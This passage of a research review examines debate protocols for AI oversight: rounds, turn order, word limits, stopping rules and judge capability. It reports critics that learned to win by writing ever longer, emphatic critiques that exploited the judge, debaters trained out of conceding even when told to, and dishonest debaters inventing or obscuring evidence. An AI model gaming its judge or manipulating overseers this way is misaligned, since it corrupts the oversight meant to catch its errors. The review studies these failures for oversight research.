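The experiments also made their judges weak in different ways. The weakened Gemini judge was still paired with a critic that was much better at mathematics. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, so a longer exchange could add little.

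### Earlier comparisons

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading comprehension questions before human judges, with one turn in one experiment and two in another. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Because these were separate experiments, comparing them shows little about the value of the second turn.

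Kenton and colleagues (2024) directly compared one round with three. Their main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters, four models of different strengths as judges, and 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three datasets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, everyone had the same information. Debate was more accurate than consultancy on every type of task, but the number of rounds had no significant effect. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also found no significant effect of the number of rounds in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used questions about short stories.

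These results do not rule out a small benefit. If a judge is right about 70% of the time, chance can shift its measured accuracy on 128 questions by about eight percentage points either way. Pooling several datasets reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also point out that models might learn to use later rounds better if trained on debate. In the 2026 training experiment, this seems to have happened only with the weakened judge.

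Letting the judge ask questions did not help either. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment after each round or only read the finished transcript. This surprised them, because a judge could use the comments to steer the debaters towards whatever was still unclear. Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect in a preliminary test with a model as the judge.

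### Who speaks first and last

If the debaters take turns, the second speaker has the last word. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared turn-taking with simultaneous speech, in which neither debater sees the other's argument until the round is over. They found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy and concluded that the asymmetry is unimportant.

Judges can be equally accurate on average in simultaneous and turn-based debates even if speaking last gives a debater an advantage. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when the debaters speak simultaneously. When they take turns, the judge might be right 80% of the time if the honest debater speaks last and 60% if the dishonest one does. If both orders are equally common, the average is still 70%. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to report accuracy separately for each order.

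The format can also change how well some debaters do. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compares models by their Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses. GPT-4o did much better in simultaneous debates, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the debaters took turns. The ratings of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. If an honest and a dishonest debater respond differently to the format, the choice of format could affect the verdict.

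Even when debaters speak simultaneously, one argument has to come first in the transcript. Khan and colleagues found that model judges systematically preferred one position, so they had the judge read every debate twice, once in each order. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that judges often had such preferences, and more strongly in debate than in the other protocols. But presenting questions in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, so they recommend choosing the order at random.

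In cooperative discussions, speaking first can be an advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes groups of one strong and two weak models that speak in turn. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group's final answer was more accurate. These models were trying to find an answer together, so the result may not apply to opponents who address a judge.

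These experiments do not test Glazer and Rubinstein's prediction about alternating, because none of them gave the judge a rule about which replies succeed.

### Word limits

Extra rounds also add words, which might help regardless of who writes them. To check this, Arcadia Alignment replaced the debate with longer thinking by the proposer, adding as much text as the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still gave better results on programming and visual puzzles, but extra thinking worked better for proofs. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent advisers instead of one, but on programming problems this did not close the gap between consultancy and debate.

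More words can also mislead the judge. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2026), a critic without a word limit learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favour long answers. It wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every question. Limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. At the 150-word limit, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

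This limit protects the judge, whereas Vreeswijk's caps were meant to save time. Kenton and colleagues (2026) think that, with current models and protocols, training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless some measure of this kind restricts them. But the limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error. A higher limit would help both honest and manipulative critics, so the best limit probably depends on how easily length sways the judge.

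Khan and colleagues used word limits to make their comparison of debate and consultancy fair. Each debater had 150 words per round and a consultant had 300, so the judge read at most 900 words over three rounds in either case. The limits rule out length as the reason debate did better, but they don't show whether 900 words is a good limit.

### When the debate stops

In all the comparisons of rounds above that used AI debaters, each debate had a number of turns fixed in advance. These comparisons therefore provide no direct evidence about debates in which the judge can stop early or ask for another round.

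Training may discourage debaters from resigning, although Irving and colleagues wanted debates to end that way. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic often conceded at first but rarely did so later, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that went against the solver, so by conceding it gave up any votes a weak objection might have won. Preliminary versions that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

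Irving and colleagues suggested asking whether the judge is still changing sides near the end of a debate. By that test, one critique was enough for Elasky and colleagues' judges, who rarely changed their verdicts when they also saw the rebuttals.

Another possible rule is to stop once the judge is confident. The human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time. Keeping only judgements made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the same threshold raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. A threshold of 85% raised it only to 75% and left fewer than a third of the judgements.

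A judge's confidence is therefore a useful sign that the verdict is right, but this does not show that judges should use it to decide when to stop a debate. The researchers measured confidence after debates of fixed length. If confidence could end a debate, a debater might put its most impressive argument first, before the other side could answer. It is also unclear whether another round would help when the judge is unsure.

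Some discussions end when the participants agree. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models took turns giving verdicts on moral dilemmas, and the length of the discussion depended on who spoke first. Nearly 90% of discussions ended after one round when Claude spoke before GPT, compared with 40% when GPT spoke first. The study had no judge and no accuracy score.

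Requiring judges to agree can make the verdict less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then had to reach a consensus through discussion. Their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority usually gave way, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion barely changed human judges' accuracy, which was 63% before and 62% after. A vote weighted by each person's confidence, without discussion, reached 65%.

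### Experiments with fixed rules

Other experiments keep the number of rounds, the word limits and the turn order fixed, so their accuracy figures are evidence about the protocol as a whole but not about any one of these rules.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They spoke simultaneously for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The 507 human participants, spread over five versions of the experiment, were not experts in these subjects. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated questions about short stories that the judge could not read. The first figure in each cell below is accuracy without help from debaters or a consultant.

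| Experiment | Judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 84.9% → 90.4% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 79.0% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Gemma 3 4B | Not tested | 72.3% → 47.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
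| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |

The 16-point gain for people in the first row may overstate the advantage of debate. The people who read debates started ten points less accurate than those who questioned a consultant, so they had more room to improve. At the end, the two groups' accuracy differed by about nine points.

The decline after debate was statistically significant for Gemma but not for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models often answered correctly before the debate, and a persuasive opponent could lead them to abandon the correct answer. People who start with a false belief have more to gain from hearing the other side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also concerns judges with existing opinions, here about COVID-19, and compares debate with consultancy.

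Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people as debaters and judges. The judges had not read the text and began with no strong opinion. Debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions, the best strategy for both debaters may lead to arguments too complex for the judge, and the debate may end in stalemate. More rounds would not necessarily resolve this.

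*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a model to debate copies of itself in a simultaneous format. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The training changed the debaters' skill while the format stayed the same, so the gain is evidence that practice helps the judge, but not that simultaneous speech does.

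### Quotations and stronger judges

Verified quotations may partly explain why debate succeeds when the judge cannot read the text. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software marked each quotation that matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only those. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot that the judge could not detect. When human judges made mistakes, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

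This could also make extra rounds look less useful than they are elsewhere. If one quotation settles a question and both debaters have read the story, the honest debater can present it in the first round. A question that takes many steps of reasoning might need more rounds. However, Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics and logic questions without hidden texts, and the number of rounds made no significant difference there either, so quotations cannot be the whole explanation.

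They also found that judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On questions without a hidden article, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Debate can help on those questions only if the debaters contribute reasoning that the judge can follow but would not have found.

Whether a judge can do this depends on its ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' performance on a test of truthfulness rose with their general capability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports, in an update that adds mathematics questions, that debate beats consultancy once the judge is above a certain level of capability. This level can't be the same score on every task, because the two judges that benefited on logic puzzles could solve only 13% and 29% of the puzzles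 alone, whereas the two that did not benefit on programming could solve 52% and 59% of the problems.

The best current models are stronger than any of the judges in these experiments. A stronger judge might need fewer rounds because it can check a critique for itself, as the normal judge in the 2026 training experiment seems to have done. But it might also be able to follow a long exchange that would have confused the older judges, and so benefit from rounds that did not help them. Testing the same debaters over one, two and three rounds with judges of different strengths would help to separate these effects.
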